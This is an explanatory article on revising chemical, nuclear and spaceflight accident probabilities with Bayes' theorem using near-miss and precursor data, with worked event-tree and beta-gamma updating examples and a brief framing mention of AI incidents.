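# Bayesian updating of process accident probabilities from near misses and precursors, and whether it could work for AI incidents

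## Why can a plant not learn its accident probability from accidents alone?

Engineers use Bayesian updating to estimate how often a chemical plant, refinery or offshore platform will have a major accident, and to revise the estimate as the plant runs. They start with failure probabilities for the devices and people that are meant to stop a disturbance from becoming a disaster. Each time a disturbance tests these safeguards, the engineers revise the probabilities using Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining earlier beliefs with new data. The nuclear industry adopted the approach first. Kalantarnia (2009), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment Using Accident Precursor Data and Bayesian Theory*, credits Meel and Seider with pioneering its use in the chemical industry in 2006. Advanced AI presents a similar problem, because incidents are accumulating but the catastrophe that worries researchers has not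 happened.

Severe accidents are so rare that a single plant has almost none to count. Explosions and fires at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005, but most refineries run for decades without anything comparable. The usual way to estimate a probability is to divide the number of events by the number of opportunities, so a plant with no accidents gets an estimate of zero. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) describes a Canadian broadcast in which one speaker drew this conclusion, calling the safety of a series of gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure there. An opponent replied that the risk could be very small but never zero.

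Suppose a plant has run for t years without a major accident, and accidents arrive at random at a constant yearly rate. The chance of so long a clean record is e^(−rate × t), which falls to 5% when the rate is about 3/t. Any higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 3/t the 95% upper limit on the rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons reporting operations with zero mortality. After n operations without a given complication, its probability could still be as high as 3/n, provided n is above 30.

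For a single plant, thirty years without an accident put the rule's upper limit at 0.1 a year, which still allows for one accident a decade. To show from the accident record alone that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year, a company would need about 30,000 plant-years without an accident. That is a thousand plants for thirty years each, all similar enough to count as one. Even one accident in thirty years leaves the rate very uncertain, since it is compatible, at the 95% level, with anything from about one in 1,200 years to one in five. The company has also probably rebuilt the unit since the accident, so the record may not apply to the current plant.

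The upper limit is also a poor best guess. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, call it overly conservative for that purpose and propose 1/(2.5n) instead. Breitung and Maes prefer a Bayesian estimate that initially treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives 1/(n + 2). After 30 trials without a failure, the simple ratio gives 0, Quigley and Revie's formula gives 1.3%, Breitung and Maes's gives 3.1%, and the upper limit is 10%. Quigley and Revie object that the "equally likely" assumption pulls the estimate toward one half, which is implausible for a rare event. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the real information available when an event has not yet occurred, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting advice. For a plant, most of that information concerns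 the parts of an accident.

### Breaking the accident into parts

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) calculates how often accidents are expected and how much harm they would do. Kalantarnia divides it into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the outcome would be. Because there are too few accidents to answer the second question directly, analysts break an accident into smaller events, each common enough for data to exist, and combine their probabilities.

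Suppose a pump is filling a storage tank with a flammable liquid and the level passes its safe limit. This is the initiating event, the disturbance that starts a possible accident sequence. Three barriers (devices, procedures or people meant to stop the sequence) stand between the overfill and a ruptured tank. A high-level alarm should sound, an operator should stop the pump, and if the pump keeps running, a relief valve should open and pass the excess to a catch tank.

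An event tree follows the overfill through these barriers in order, splitting into success and failure at each one. In this illustrative example, the tank overfills once in ten years, and the alarm fails to sound on 2% of overfills. The operator fails to stop the pump 10% of the time when the alarm sounds, and fails to notice the level 80% of the time when it doesn't. The relief valve sticks shut 1% of the times it should open. Multiplying the numbers along a path gives the probability of its outcome, called an end state.

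| Alarm | Operator | Relief valve | End state | Probability per overfill | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sounds | stops pump | not needed | safe recovery | 0.88200 | 0.0882 |
| sounds | fails to act | opens | spill to catch tank | 0.09702 | 0.0097 |
| sounds | fails to act | sticks | rupture | 0.00098 | 0.000098 |
| silent | notices, stops pump | not needed | safe recovery | 0.00400 | 0.0004 |
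| silent | fails to notice | opens | spill to catch tank | 0.01584 | 0.0016 |
| silent | fails to notice | sticks | rupture | 0.00016 | 0.000016 |

The two rupture paths add up to 0.000114 a year, or about one rupture every 8,800 years. No single tank's record could confirm that figure directly, but each number behind it describes something engineers can observe or test. Most of the risk lies on the path where the alarm works but the operator fails.

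Engineers can estimate the overfill frequency with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough. Suppose the tank overfills in a given year either because the level gauge sticks (probability 0.06), or because someone orders too large a delivery (0.2) and nobody checks the free space (0.2). The AND gate multiplies the last two, giving 0.04. The OR gate adds 0.06 and 0.04 and subtracts their product, to avoid double-counting years when both occur. The result is 0.098, close to the one in ten used above. Engineers call a diagram with the fault tree on the left, the overfill in the middle and the event tree on the right a bow-tie, after its shape.

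Decomposition can underestimate the probability of an accident when it wrongly treats failures as independent. The tree gives the relief valve the same 1% failure probability whether or not the alarm worked. If poor maintenance has let both decay, they will fail together more often than multiplying their separate probabilities predicts. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the product of a workshop across several hazardous industries, points out that operating data can expose this error, because events involving both failures will occur more often than the tree predicts.

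Analysts can also overestimate risk by being cautious at every step. Suppose three successive barriers have each had 30 trials without a failure. Setting each failure probability at its upper limit of 10% gives a joint failure probability of 1 in 1,000, while Quigley and Revie's estimate for each barrier gives about 1 in 420,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this compounding.

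### An estimate frozen at the design stage

An engineer designing a new tank has no operating record for it. He takes failure rates for similar types of alarms and valves from published collections, fills the gaps with expert judgement and compares the resulting risk with a limit. If the risk is too high, he changes the design and recalculates until it passes. The calculation then usually goes into the safety file and is not updated.

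Meanwhile, the plant changes. Kalantarnia lists process upsets, ageing equipment and human intervention among the things a conventional QRA does not capture. Suppose staff cuts leave one operator watching twice as many tanks, and he now fails to act on three alarms in ten. In the tree above, the rupture frequency rises to once in about 3,200 years, nearly three times the figure in the file, even though the tank, alarm and valve are unchanged.

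*Foresight in process industry through dynamic risk assessment* (2018) says that most quantitative risk assessment (QRA) methods evaluate risk "in a frozen instant of the system life", and that research on dynamic alternatives had not yet led to any real implementation. *Dynamic risk analysis for Seveso sites*, which covers sites regulated under European law because of their large stocks of dangerous substances, likewise describes their risk studies as giving a static picture of a system that keeps evolving or degrading. Recalculating with the same generic rates would not help much, because the engineers need data from the plant itself, and accidents will not provide them.

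### Near misses, precursors and demands

In the tank example, barriers stop about 880 overfills for every one that ends in a rupture. Each stopped overfill is a near miss, which is an abnormal event that a barrier or chance stopped before it did serious harm. A precursor is any event or condition that forms part of a possible accident sequence. Precursors include near misses, but also conditions such as a relief valve that an inspector finds corroded shut during a routine inspection. A demand is an occasion on which a barrier has to act and either works or fails. One overfill can place a demand on all three barriers, or on only two if the operator stops the pump.

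Precursors are common and often easier to study than accidents. The National Academy of Engineering notes that after an explosion, the damage may be too severe for investigators to reconstruct events, and fear of liability may keep witnesses quiet. After a near miss, the equipment is usually intact and people are more willing to talk. Some disasters had many precursors. Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther (2005) note in *Flirting with Disaster* that tyres had burst and penetrated Concorde fuel tanks on five flights before the crash of 2000.

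Organisations define near misses and precursors differently. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as a sequence of events one short of an accident. According to Phimister and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reserves "precursor" for events that could lead to a reactor core melting and that pass a set level of severity, such as the complete failure of one safety system. The Veterans Administration hospitals' reporting system accepts any safety-related event, and even ideas for improvement. A narrow definition can hide danger. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes two aircraft that nearly collided over La Guardia Airport in New York. Controllers did not report the event because it did not fit the formal definition of an operational error.

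The definition of a near miss affects the failure probability that an analyst calculates from the reports. Suppose one company logs every overfill as a near miss, and another logs only those in which the relief valve had to open. With identical tanks, the alarm might be silent in 2% of the first company's reports and 14% of the second's, because an overfill is far more likely to reach the valve when the alarm is silent. An analyst who treated the second company's reports as a complete list of demands on the alarm would overstate its failure probability sevenfold. The calculation needs the demands on which the barrier worked as well as those on which it failed, but near-miss schemes often omit the routine successes, and staff never report some events at all.

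### Revising one barrier

Once the engineer has a record of demands, he can use Bayes' theorem to revise the alarm's failure probability. Suppose that inspections of 900 alarms of its type found 800 sound and 100 worn, and that a sound alarm fails on 1 demand in 100 and a worn one on 1 in 10. The engineer does not know which kind his tank has, so his prior, before any data from the tank, is odds of eight to one that the alarm is sound. These odds imply an overall failure probability of 2%, the figure in the tree.

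Then the tank overfills and the alarm stays silent. The likelihood is the probability of this observation under each possibility, which is 1% if the alarm is sound and 10% if it is worn. If all 900 alarms had faced one demand, 8 sound ones and 10 worn ones would have failed. His alarm belongs among those 18, so the probability that it is worn has risen from one in nine to five in nine. This revised probability is the posterior, and it implies a 6% chance of failure on the next demand. With the new figure in the event tree, the expected interval between ruptures falls from about 8,800 years to about 7,000. If the alarm had gone off instead, its failure probability would have fallen only from 2% to 1.9%, since sound and worn alarms both work most of the time. In practice engineers spread the prior over a continuous range of values, but the reasoning is the same and the formulas are simple.

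The National Academy of Engineering calls near misses inherently ambiguous, because each one is evidence of both danger (something went wrong) and safety (no accident followed). Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA took them as evidence of safety. Foam had broken off the external tank in 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs, and managers came to regard it as inevitable and tolerable. An event tree helps with this ambiguity by splitting the evidence between the barriers. If an overfill gets past a silent alarm and an inattentive operator but stops at the relief valve, it counts against the alarm and the operator and in favour of the valve.

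Later barriers are called on less often, though, so they produce less evidence. A depot with twenty such tanks would have two overfills a year, but its relief valves would have to open only about once in four and a half years. In thirty years, the valves would have to open about seven times and would most likely never fail. Seven successes in a row cannot exclude, at the 95% level, a valve that sticks one time in three. Bench tests can add trials, but a clean valve on a bench is not the same as a fouled one on a tank. So the last barrier, where a failure matters most, has the same shortage of data that ruled out counting accidents.

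## How did nuclear regulators turn a single near miss into an accident probability?

Nuclear regulators faced the same shortage of data on the last barriers, so they used a model. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts calculate how close each event that happened at a reactor came to core damage, in which the fuel loses its cooling and overheats. The NRC keeps a risk model of each US plant, built from linked event trees and fault trees. The analysts mark the initiating event as having happened and whatever failed as failed, and leave everything else at its usual failure probability. The model then gives the probability that the remaining barriers would have failed too, which the NRC calls the conditional core damage probability. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette,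 2021) describes it as the remaining distance to core damage.

The same calculation works for the storage tank. Before anyone knows how the barriers behaved, an overfill has a 0.11% chance of ending in a rupture. If the alarm stays silent, analysts treat it as failed, and the chance rises to 80% × 1% = 0.8%, about seven times higher. They use this figure even if the operator happened to notice the level and stop the pump. Treating the operator's success as certain would make the probability zero, as it would for every near miss, because none of them ended in an accident. So analysts treat a barrier that worked as one that could have failed, and the result reflects how much protection was left.

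### Initiating events and degraded conditions

Equipment can also fail when nothing else is going wrong. An inspector may discover, for example, that a reactor's emergency generator could not have started at any time in the past three months. The NRC calls this a degraded condition, as opposed to an initiating event such as an automatic shutdown or the loss of power from the grid. According to *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the NRC scores a degraded condition by how much it raised the probability of core damage while the equipment was out of action. In the tank example, a relief valve corroded shut for a year would have raised the chance of a rupture in that year from 0.011% to 1.1%, so the condition scores about 1.1%.

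For a reactor, the score depends on the chance that an initiating event, such as a loss of grid power, would have occurred while the equipment was out of service. In the US data that Ayoub and colleagues use, a plant loses grid power about 0.03 times a year, which gives a 0.8% chance over three months. If a generator was dead for those three months, and this added 1 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage after a power loss, the condition scores 0.8% × 0.1%, or 8 in a million.

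A degraded condition counts as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million. An initiating event must score at least 1 in a million or the plant's own score for a benchmark upset, whichever is higher. The benchmark is a lasting loss of both the feedwater and the condenser that normally carries away the reactor's heat, with all safety equipment working. This threshold excludes routine shutdowns in which no safety equipment failed. The NRC calls a precursor "important" from 1 in 10,000 and "significant" from 1 in 1,000, and uses the significant ones in its reports to Congress. Its goal at the time of its 1999 report was no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC, 1999).

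### Two events from 2024

On 21 March 2024 a main transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire also damaged the transformer that should then have brought grid power to one of the plant's two sets of safety equipment, so an emergency diesel generator powered that set instead. The fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out. Meanwhile, the valves feeding water to the steam generators had switched to manual control and let in too much water. This cooled the reactor, and its pressure fell far enough to trigger the signal for emergency water injection, but recovered before the pumps delivered any.

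In the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) outlines how analysts modelled a reactor shutdown with the second transformer failed and obtained a conditional core damage probability of 6 in a million. This is below Waterford's benchmark of 18 in a million, so the fire does not count as a precursor. Hunter's listed inputs do not include the feedwater trouble, which the operators corrected by hand.

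Four months later, Unit 1 of the South Texas plant lost its grid power. The reactor shut down automatically, and the diesel generators and backup feedwater pumps started. This event scored 4 in a million, less than the Waterford fire, but it counts as a precursor because the benchmark at South Texas is lower. A yearly count of precursors can therefore include one event and leave out a more dangerous one.

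### The estimate of 1982

The programme grew out of the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review group, the Lewis Committee, recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse real events in the same way. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

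The first major report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), covered 1969 to 1979. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Minarick and Kukielka screened 19,400 event reports, reviewed 529 in detail, and identified 169 precursors and 52 significant events ("significant" did not yet have its present meaning). Three Mile Island ranked first, with a score of 100% because its core was actually damaged, and a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama ranked second.

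Adding up scores like these and dividing by the total years of reactor operation gives a frequency for the whole industry. The 1982 estimate was 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one every two to six years in a fleet of 100 reactors. This was 30 to 90 times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC named three major contributors: the accident at Three Mile Island and two near misses, one at Browns Ferry and the other a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California. The range is narrow for an estimate that depended so heavily on three events.

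The dispute began before publication. Bernero (1982), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Draft Report*, told his NRC colleagues that the methods were "somewhat controversial", and that someone had asked whether the calculation used conditional probabilities when it should have used absolute ones. After publication, Dairyland Power Cooperative, which owned a small Wisconsin reactor, wrote *Inaccuracies Reported in NUREG/CR-2497* (1982) to complain of errors in the report. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, examined incomplete event data, hidden statistical assumptions and the overall frequency. They worked for Science Applications, which also employed Minarick and Kukielka. In an October 1983 memo, the NRC attributed the controversy to the comparatively high estimate.

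### Counting the same accident more than once

Adding the scores can overstate the accident frequency even when every score is correct. Suppose a fleet runs for 1,000 reactor-years, each reactor loses grid power 0.03 times a year, and its only backup generator is out of order 2% of the time. The core is damaged if the power fails while the backup is out of order. This happens on average 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006 times per reactor-year, or 0.6 times over the 1,000 reactor-years. But the analysts would collect scores from three places.

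| Evidence | Expected in 1,000 reactor-years | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power fails, backup starts | 29.4 events | 0.02 each | 0.59 |
| Power fails, backup out of order | 0.6 accidents | 1 each | 0.60 |
| Backup out of order, power stays on | about 20 reactor-years | 0.03 per year | 0.60 |

Each row alone gives a fair estimate of the number of accidents, but the rows add up to 1.8, three times too many. With a second backup there would be seven rows, because every combination of failures short of the accident adds an estimate. The thresholds have the opposite effect because they keep many small scores out of the sum. Bier, Abramson, and Cooke and Goossens analysed the double counting. The 1982 estimate was susceptible to it because Minarick and Kukielka had combined an actual accident with near misses.

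The estimate fell in the next report, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, which covers 1980 and 1981. Analysts found that most initiating events and equipment failures had become less frequent, although they could not show that every decrease was statistically significant.

### The recent record

Plant owners sent the NRC 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and found nine precursors among the other 24. The compulsory reporting system missed a tenth, a failed generator at Waterford, which an inspection found. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. The NRC reported that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", which take significant precursors into account.

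Hunter finds no significant trend in the overall rate of precursors (p = 0.6), and a decrease among boiling-water reactors (p = 0.05). He concludes that the owners' risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. But with about seven precursors a year, a moderate rise could easily go undetected. Emergency diesel generators accounted for 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the record set in 1990–1992, and even this is not a statistically significant trend.

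Two important precursors, both losses of grid power, make up about 65% of the decade's total score, and the other 72 precursors make up the rest. The generators that have been failing more often are the main protection against losses of grid power.

### Letting the near miss revise the model

The conditional probability calculation uses the model's existing failure probabilities. But a generator that fails to start is also evidence about how often generators fail, just as the silent alarm was evidence about how reliable the tank's alarm was. The risk analyst Stan Kaplan proposed applying Bayes' theorem to precursors, with the space shuttle as his example. Bier and Yi later worked on barriers whose failures are linked.

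An accident estimate can depend on which precursor is counted, as the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles show. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell (2004) recalls a study of the first 33 flights in which she and a student used poorly glued tiles as the precursor. They estimated that tile failure would destroy the orbiter on about 1 flight in 1,000. A NASA contractor later counted tiles lost in flight instead. Only one had come off in the first 68 flights, and the calculated risk fell to 1 in 3,000. Then two more came off, and it went back to about 1 in 1,000. Paté-Cornell argues that lost tiles were too rare to support an estimate, whereas technicians could find weak bonds before a tile fell off.

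Suppose engineers think a lost tile is equally likely to destroy the orbiter 1 time in 5 or 1 time in 100, so their average estimate is 10.5%. The chance that three lost tiles cause no accident is 51% if the true rate is 1 in 5 and 97% if it is 1 in 100. After three such losses, the average therefore falls to 7.6%, which is slightly reassuring about the structure under the tiles. But if the engineers had expected only one tile to come off in that time, the losses might also triple their estimate of how often the glue fails and a tile comes off. The risk per flight is the product of these two estimates, so it would more than double.

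### NASA's process

NASA started from the NRC's method when developing its own precursor analysis, but replaced the probabilities with grades. *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process* (Maggio, Groen and colleagues) describes three trial sessions on shuttle anomalies, beginning in November 2007. Engineers and risk analysts identified the physical mechanism behind each anomaly and defined a more serious failure it could cause. They then graded how likely the mechanism was to cause that failure, and how likely the failure was to have severe consequences. They also considered whether the same mechanism could act elsewhere on the orbiter, perhaps more severely.

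This last step addresses a weakness in the NRC's calculation, which covers only the accident sequences already in the model. When the group analyzed one anomaly further, they found that the shuttle's risk model left out the relevant scenario because analysts had earlier considered it too improbable to include. Entering the anomaly in the model would therefore have shown no path to an accident. The group recommended reconsidering the scenario.

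The group also restricted the evidence that engineers could use. Engineers needed at least two types of evidence to call an outcome "unlikely", and they could not cite operating experience to show that something would not happen. Maggio and colleagues feared that engineers would otherwise come to accept faults as normal, as NASA managers had done with the foam before the loss of Columbia. The rule discards some information, since every safe flight is evidence under Bayes' theorem. But 100 safe flights are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% per flight at the 95% confidence level, so the rule loses little information about rare catastrophes.

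### Why chemical plants could not simply copy the method

In the late 1980s Cooke, Goossens and colleagues in the Netherlands studied whether the NRC's method could work in the chemical industry. The main obstacles were that chemical plants lacked detailed risk models that analysts could run for each event, and that no rule required their owners to report events the way reactor owners must.

The models would have taken a lot of work. Ayoub and colleagues built a deliberately simple one for pressurised-water reactors, and it still contains 11 event trees, 77 fault trees and 249 basic events, which are the individual failures at the bottom of the trees. They can adapt it to many plants because these reactors share the same physics and need the same safety functions. An ammonia store and a polymer plant have much less in common, so a model of one would be little help in modelling the other.

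Deciding what to report is also hard without a model. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) expresses doubt that anyone could precisely define reportable precursors for a system without a quantitative risk analysis. A broad definition would catch dangerous events that a narrow one misses, but it might overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Chemical engineers who wanted to learn from near misses therefore started on a smaller scale, with an event tree for a single unit and that unit's record of alarms and shutdowns.

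## How does a plant revise its probabilities as near misses accumulate?

Anjana Meel and Warren Seider, chemical engineers at the University of Pennsylvania, published such a method in 2006. In *Overview on dynamic approaches to risk management in process facilities*, Villa, Paltrinieri and Cozzani (2015) call it the first exhaustive method of its kind for process systems. They name two case studies, one on the safety systems of a reactor and one on a process that makes ethylbenzene. Yin et al. (2026) count it among the earliest practical applications in chemical process safety.

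Engineers first draw the event tree, then choose priors for each barrier's failure probability and for the yearly frequency of the initiating event. As the unit runs, they count how often each barrier was needed and how often it failed, revise the priors with those counts, and multiply the revised numbers along each branch of the tree. Meel, Seider and Oktem, in *Analysis of Management Actions, Human Behavior, and Process Reliability in Chemical Plants*, describe the same calculation for a whole plant, which predicts how often abnormal events start in each unit, how they pass through the safety systems, and what consequences follow.

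### Getting the counts from an alarm log

In *Predicting Alarm And Safety System Performance Using Simulation* (2016), Seider's later student Ian Moskowitz explains where the counts come from by dividing the range of a critical variable, such as a furnace temperature, into three zones. The temperature normally stays in the green zone. An alarm sounds when it enters the yellow zone, and a second alarm sounds when it enters the red zone. If it stays there for a set time, usually some seconds, an interlock (an automatic device with its own sensors) shuts the plant down.

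The event tree therefore has three barriers: the operator's response to the first alarm, a more forceful response to the second alarm, and the interlock. If all three fail, an accident occurs.

Every exit from the green zone is a demand on the first barrier. If the temperature reaches the red zone, the first barrier has failed and there is a demand on the second. If the interlock is triggered, the second has also failed. The number of demands on each later barrier therefore equals the number of failures of the one before it. The alarm log records all of this except whether the interlock worked, which is obvious to everyone on site.

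These counts depend on design choices and on the type of disturbance. If engineers give the interlock no delay, the operator has no time to act after the second alarm, and the second barrier fails every time by definition. To study one type of disturbance, Moskowitz simulated an unmeasured 10% drop in the heating value of the gas entering a plant that makes hydrogen from natural gas and steam. The furnace first gets hotter, because the reactions absorb less heat, and later gets cooler, because the plant burns its own waste gas, which now contains less fuel. An operator who cuts the fuel at the first alarm could make the later cooling worse. Operators might handle other disturbances far more reliably, so Moskowitz estimates failure probabilities separately for each type.

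### The two updating rules

Engineers do not know a barrier's failure probability x exactly, so they describe it with a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. They usually choose the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a+b). The parameters work like a record of earlier demands, with a failures and b successes. Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90) both have a mean of 10%, but the first is equivalent to a record of ten demands and the second to a record of a hundred.

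Suppose the barrier then fails f times in n demands. The probability of this record is proportional to x^f × (1−x)^(n−f). Bayes' theorem multiplies it by the prior, so the exponents add up, and the posterior is another beta distribution with parameters a+f and b+n−f. Its mean is

(a + f) / (a + b + n).

The posterior mean is also the probability that the barrier will fail on its next demand. It is a weighted average of the prior mean, with weight a+b, and the observed failure rate f/n, with weight n.

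The initiating event needs a different prior because its yearly frequency has no upper limit. Engineers use a gamma distribution, which gives each frequency r a weight proportional to r^(a−1) × e^(−br) and has a mean of a/b. It is worth a events in b years. If events arrive at random at a constant rate, s events in N years turn it into a gamma distribution with parameters a+s and b+N, and the mean becomes

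(a + s) / (b + N).

Some textbooks define the second parameter as 1/b instead. An engineer who mixes up the two conventions will read a mean of 10 events a year as 0.4.

An event tree takes one number on each branch, so Kalantarnia uses the mean of each distribution and multiplies the means to get the frequency of each end state. This gives the correct mean for the end state as long as the uncertainties about the barriers are independent. Multiplying medians or upper limits does not give the end state's median or upper limit. *Dynamic risk assessment using failure assessment and Bayesian theory*, which follows Meel and Seider's approach, also revises the frequency of the initiating event and the failure probabilities of the barriers.

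### A worked year

Suppose a reactor has the three barriers that Moskowitz describes. Its engineers expect about 10 upsets a year but are unsure, so they choose a Gamma(2, 0.2) prior, which is equivalent to having observed two upsets in a fifth of a year. For the probability of failure, they give each operator response a Beta(1, 9) prior, with a mean of 0.1, and the interlock a Beta(1, 99) prior, with a mean of 0.01. The expected accident frequency is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one accident in 1,000 years.

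In the first year the reactor has 20 upsets. Four get past the operator's first response, one of those gets past the second, and the interlock stops it.

| | Prior | Record | Posterior | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsets per year | Gamma(2, 0.2) | 20 in 1 year | Gamma(22, 1.2) | 10 | 18.3 |
| First response fails | Beta(1, 9) | 4 of 20 | Beta(5, 25) | 0.100 | 0.167 |
| Second response fails | Beta(1, 9) | 1 of 4 | Beta(2, 12) | 0.100 | 0.143 |
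| Interlock fails | Beta(1, 99) | 0 of 1 | Beta(1, 100) | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| Accidents per year | | | | 0.001 | 0.0043 |

The estimated accident frequency has risen more than fourfold, to about one in 230 years. The upset frequency contributed a factor of 1.83, the first response 1.67 and the second 1.43. The interlock's success lowered the estimate by 1%.

The first year's posteriors become the priors for the second year. Suppose 12 upsets occur in the second year, of which one gets past the first response and none past the second. The estimate falls to 0.0029, or about one accident in 340 years. The engineers would have reached the same number by adding the two years' counts together and updating once.

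Old counts influence the estimate as much as new ones, which is a problem when a plant changes. Suppose the first response failed on 20 of 200 demands in the first ten years, and then a new crew fails on 8 of 20. The estimate rises only from 10% to 12.6%, although the new crew is failing 40% of the time. Engineers can scale down the old parameters before they update. Shrinking them to a tenth of their size would bring the estimate to 25% in this example. However, this makes the estimate noisier in years when nothing has changed, and the formulas don't specify how quickly to discount old evidence.

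### Predicting next year's upsets

The same numbers give a forecast. Kalantarnia reproduces a formula from Meel and Seider for the number of abnormal events in the next period. The engineers don't know the true frequency, so the formula averages the Poisson distribution (the distribution of random events at a constant rate) over every frequency that the gamma posterior allows. The result is a negative binomial distribution. The probability of y upsets in the next year is

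[Γ(a+s+y) / (Γ(a+s) × y!)] × [(b+N)/(b+N+1)]^(a+s) × [1/(b+N+1)]^y,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

After the first year in the example, a+s is 22 and b+N is 1.2, so the forecast has a mean of 18.3 upsets. There is a 95% probability that the number will be between about 8 and 31. If the engineers knew the true frequency was 18.3, the range would be only about 10 to 27.

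Engineers can check this forecast within a year, but nobody can check an accident frequency of 0.0043. If the second year brings 40 upsets, either the frequency is changing or the upsets come in clusters, and in both cases the assumption of a constant rate has failed. Engineers learn little about the interlock from an accurate forecast of upsets, though, because the formula contains no information about barriers.

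### Adding the consequences

Yin et al. argue that leaving severity out of an analysis can mislead. Kalantarnia's main addition to Meel and Seider's method was to multiply each end state's probability by its cost. Her table, developed with the loss prevention group of a large oil and gas company, converts injuries, pollution and damage to reputation into five classes of dollar loss. One death falls in the $1–10 million class, and several deaths fall in the class above $10 million.

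Putting a dollar cost on each end state makes them comparable, but the total can draw attention away from the accident. Suppose an accident in the example costs 10 million dollars and an interlock shutdown costs 200,000 in lost production. After the first year, the engineers expect 0.43 successful shutdowns a year, costing about 86,000 dollars, while the expected cost of accidents is only about 43,000. A manager who wants to reduce the total might lengthen the interlock's delay to avoid shutdowns, which would leave less time to stop the accident.

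### Why a list of failures is not enough

As with the storage tank's alarm, the calculation needs the successes as well as the failures. The beta formula includes the successes in n, the total number of demands. Four failures of the first response in 20 demands give a failure probability of 16.7%, but four in 400 give 1.2%.

Most shared records in the industry are lists of incidents. Examples include an incident database that companies pool, a US Environmental Protection Agency database of risk management plans, and the European Major Accident Reporting System (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, AIChE, 2013). These records help engineers draw event trees because they show what can go wrong, but only an alarm log also records the upsets that the operator corrected within a minute and never reported.

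Alarm logs also need careful reading. In Moskowitz's hydrogen plant, the beds that purify the gas switch over roughly every minute, which makes flows, pressures and temperatures oscillate throughout the plant. If a temperature is hovering near the alarm threshold, a single disturbance could cross it many times. An analyst who counts each crossing as a separate demand will record many successes and make the first barrier look far more reliable than it is. Working from the log, the analyst will also credit the operator with every recovery, even when the temperature would have come back without help.

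Even with good records, successes are easy to miscount. Kalantarnia tests the method on losses of grid power at nuclear plants in 1993, when there were two in 37.9 reactor-years. One branch of the tree gives the probability that a relief valve does not have to open. The prior is Beta(10.56, 0.44), and the valve did not have to open in one of the two power losses, so the posterior mean should be 11.56/13, or 0.889. Kalantarnia correctly adds 1 to a, but adds 2 to b by counting both power losses instead of just the other one, and gets 0.826. In the reactor example, the same mistake would lower the failure probability of the first response from 16.7% to 14.7%. The error grows with the number of failures, so it understates the failure probability most for the worst barriers.

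### Does a near miss raise or lower the estimate?

Both can happen. The table below shows the estimated accident frequency after different first years in which no upset led to an accident. Each year starts from the same priors as the worked year, which give an expected accident frequency of 0.001.

| Upsets | Got past first response | Got past second response | Revised accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
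| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.0018 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.0011 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 0.0043 |

Ten upsets that all stop at the first barrier, the operator's first response, halve the accident estimate. The engineers expected ten upsets, so the estimated upset frequency stays the same, but they also expected one to get past the operator's first response, and none did. Twenty such upsets would nearly double the estimated upset frequency, but the accident estimate would still fall by about 40% because the first barrier worked every time.

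How far an upset gets matters more. In two of the years, one of ten upsets got past the first response. If the second response stopped it, the estimate falls slightly, to 0.0009. If the second response failed and the interlock stopped it, the estimate rises to 0.0018, even though both upsets ended safely.

If some possible first-year records would raise the estimate, others must lower it. Before the year begins, the engineers can average the revised estimates for every possible record, weighting each by the prior probability of that record. The average is exactly their prior estimate, 0.001, because otherwise they would already have a reason to change it. If the estimate climbs year after year, the prior was probably too optimistic or the plant is getting worse.

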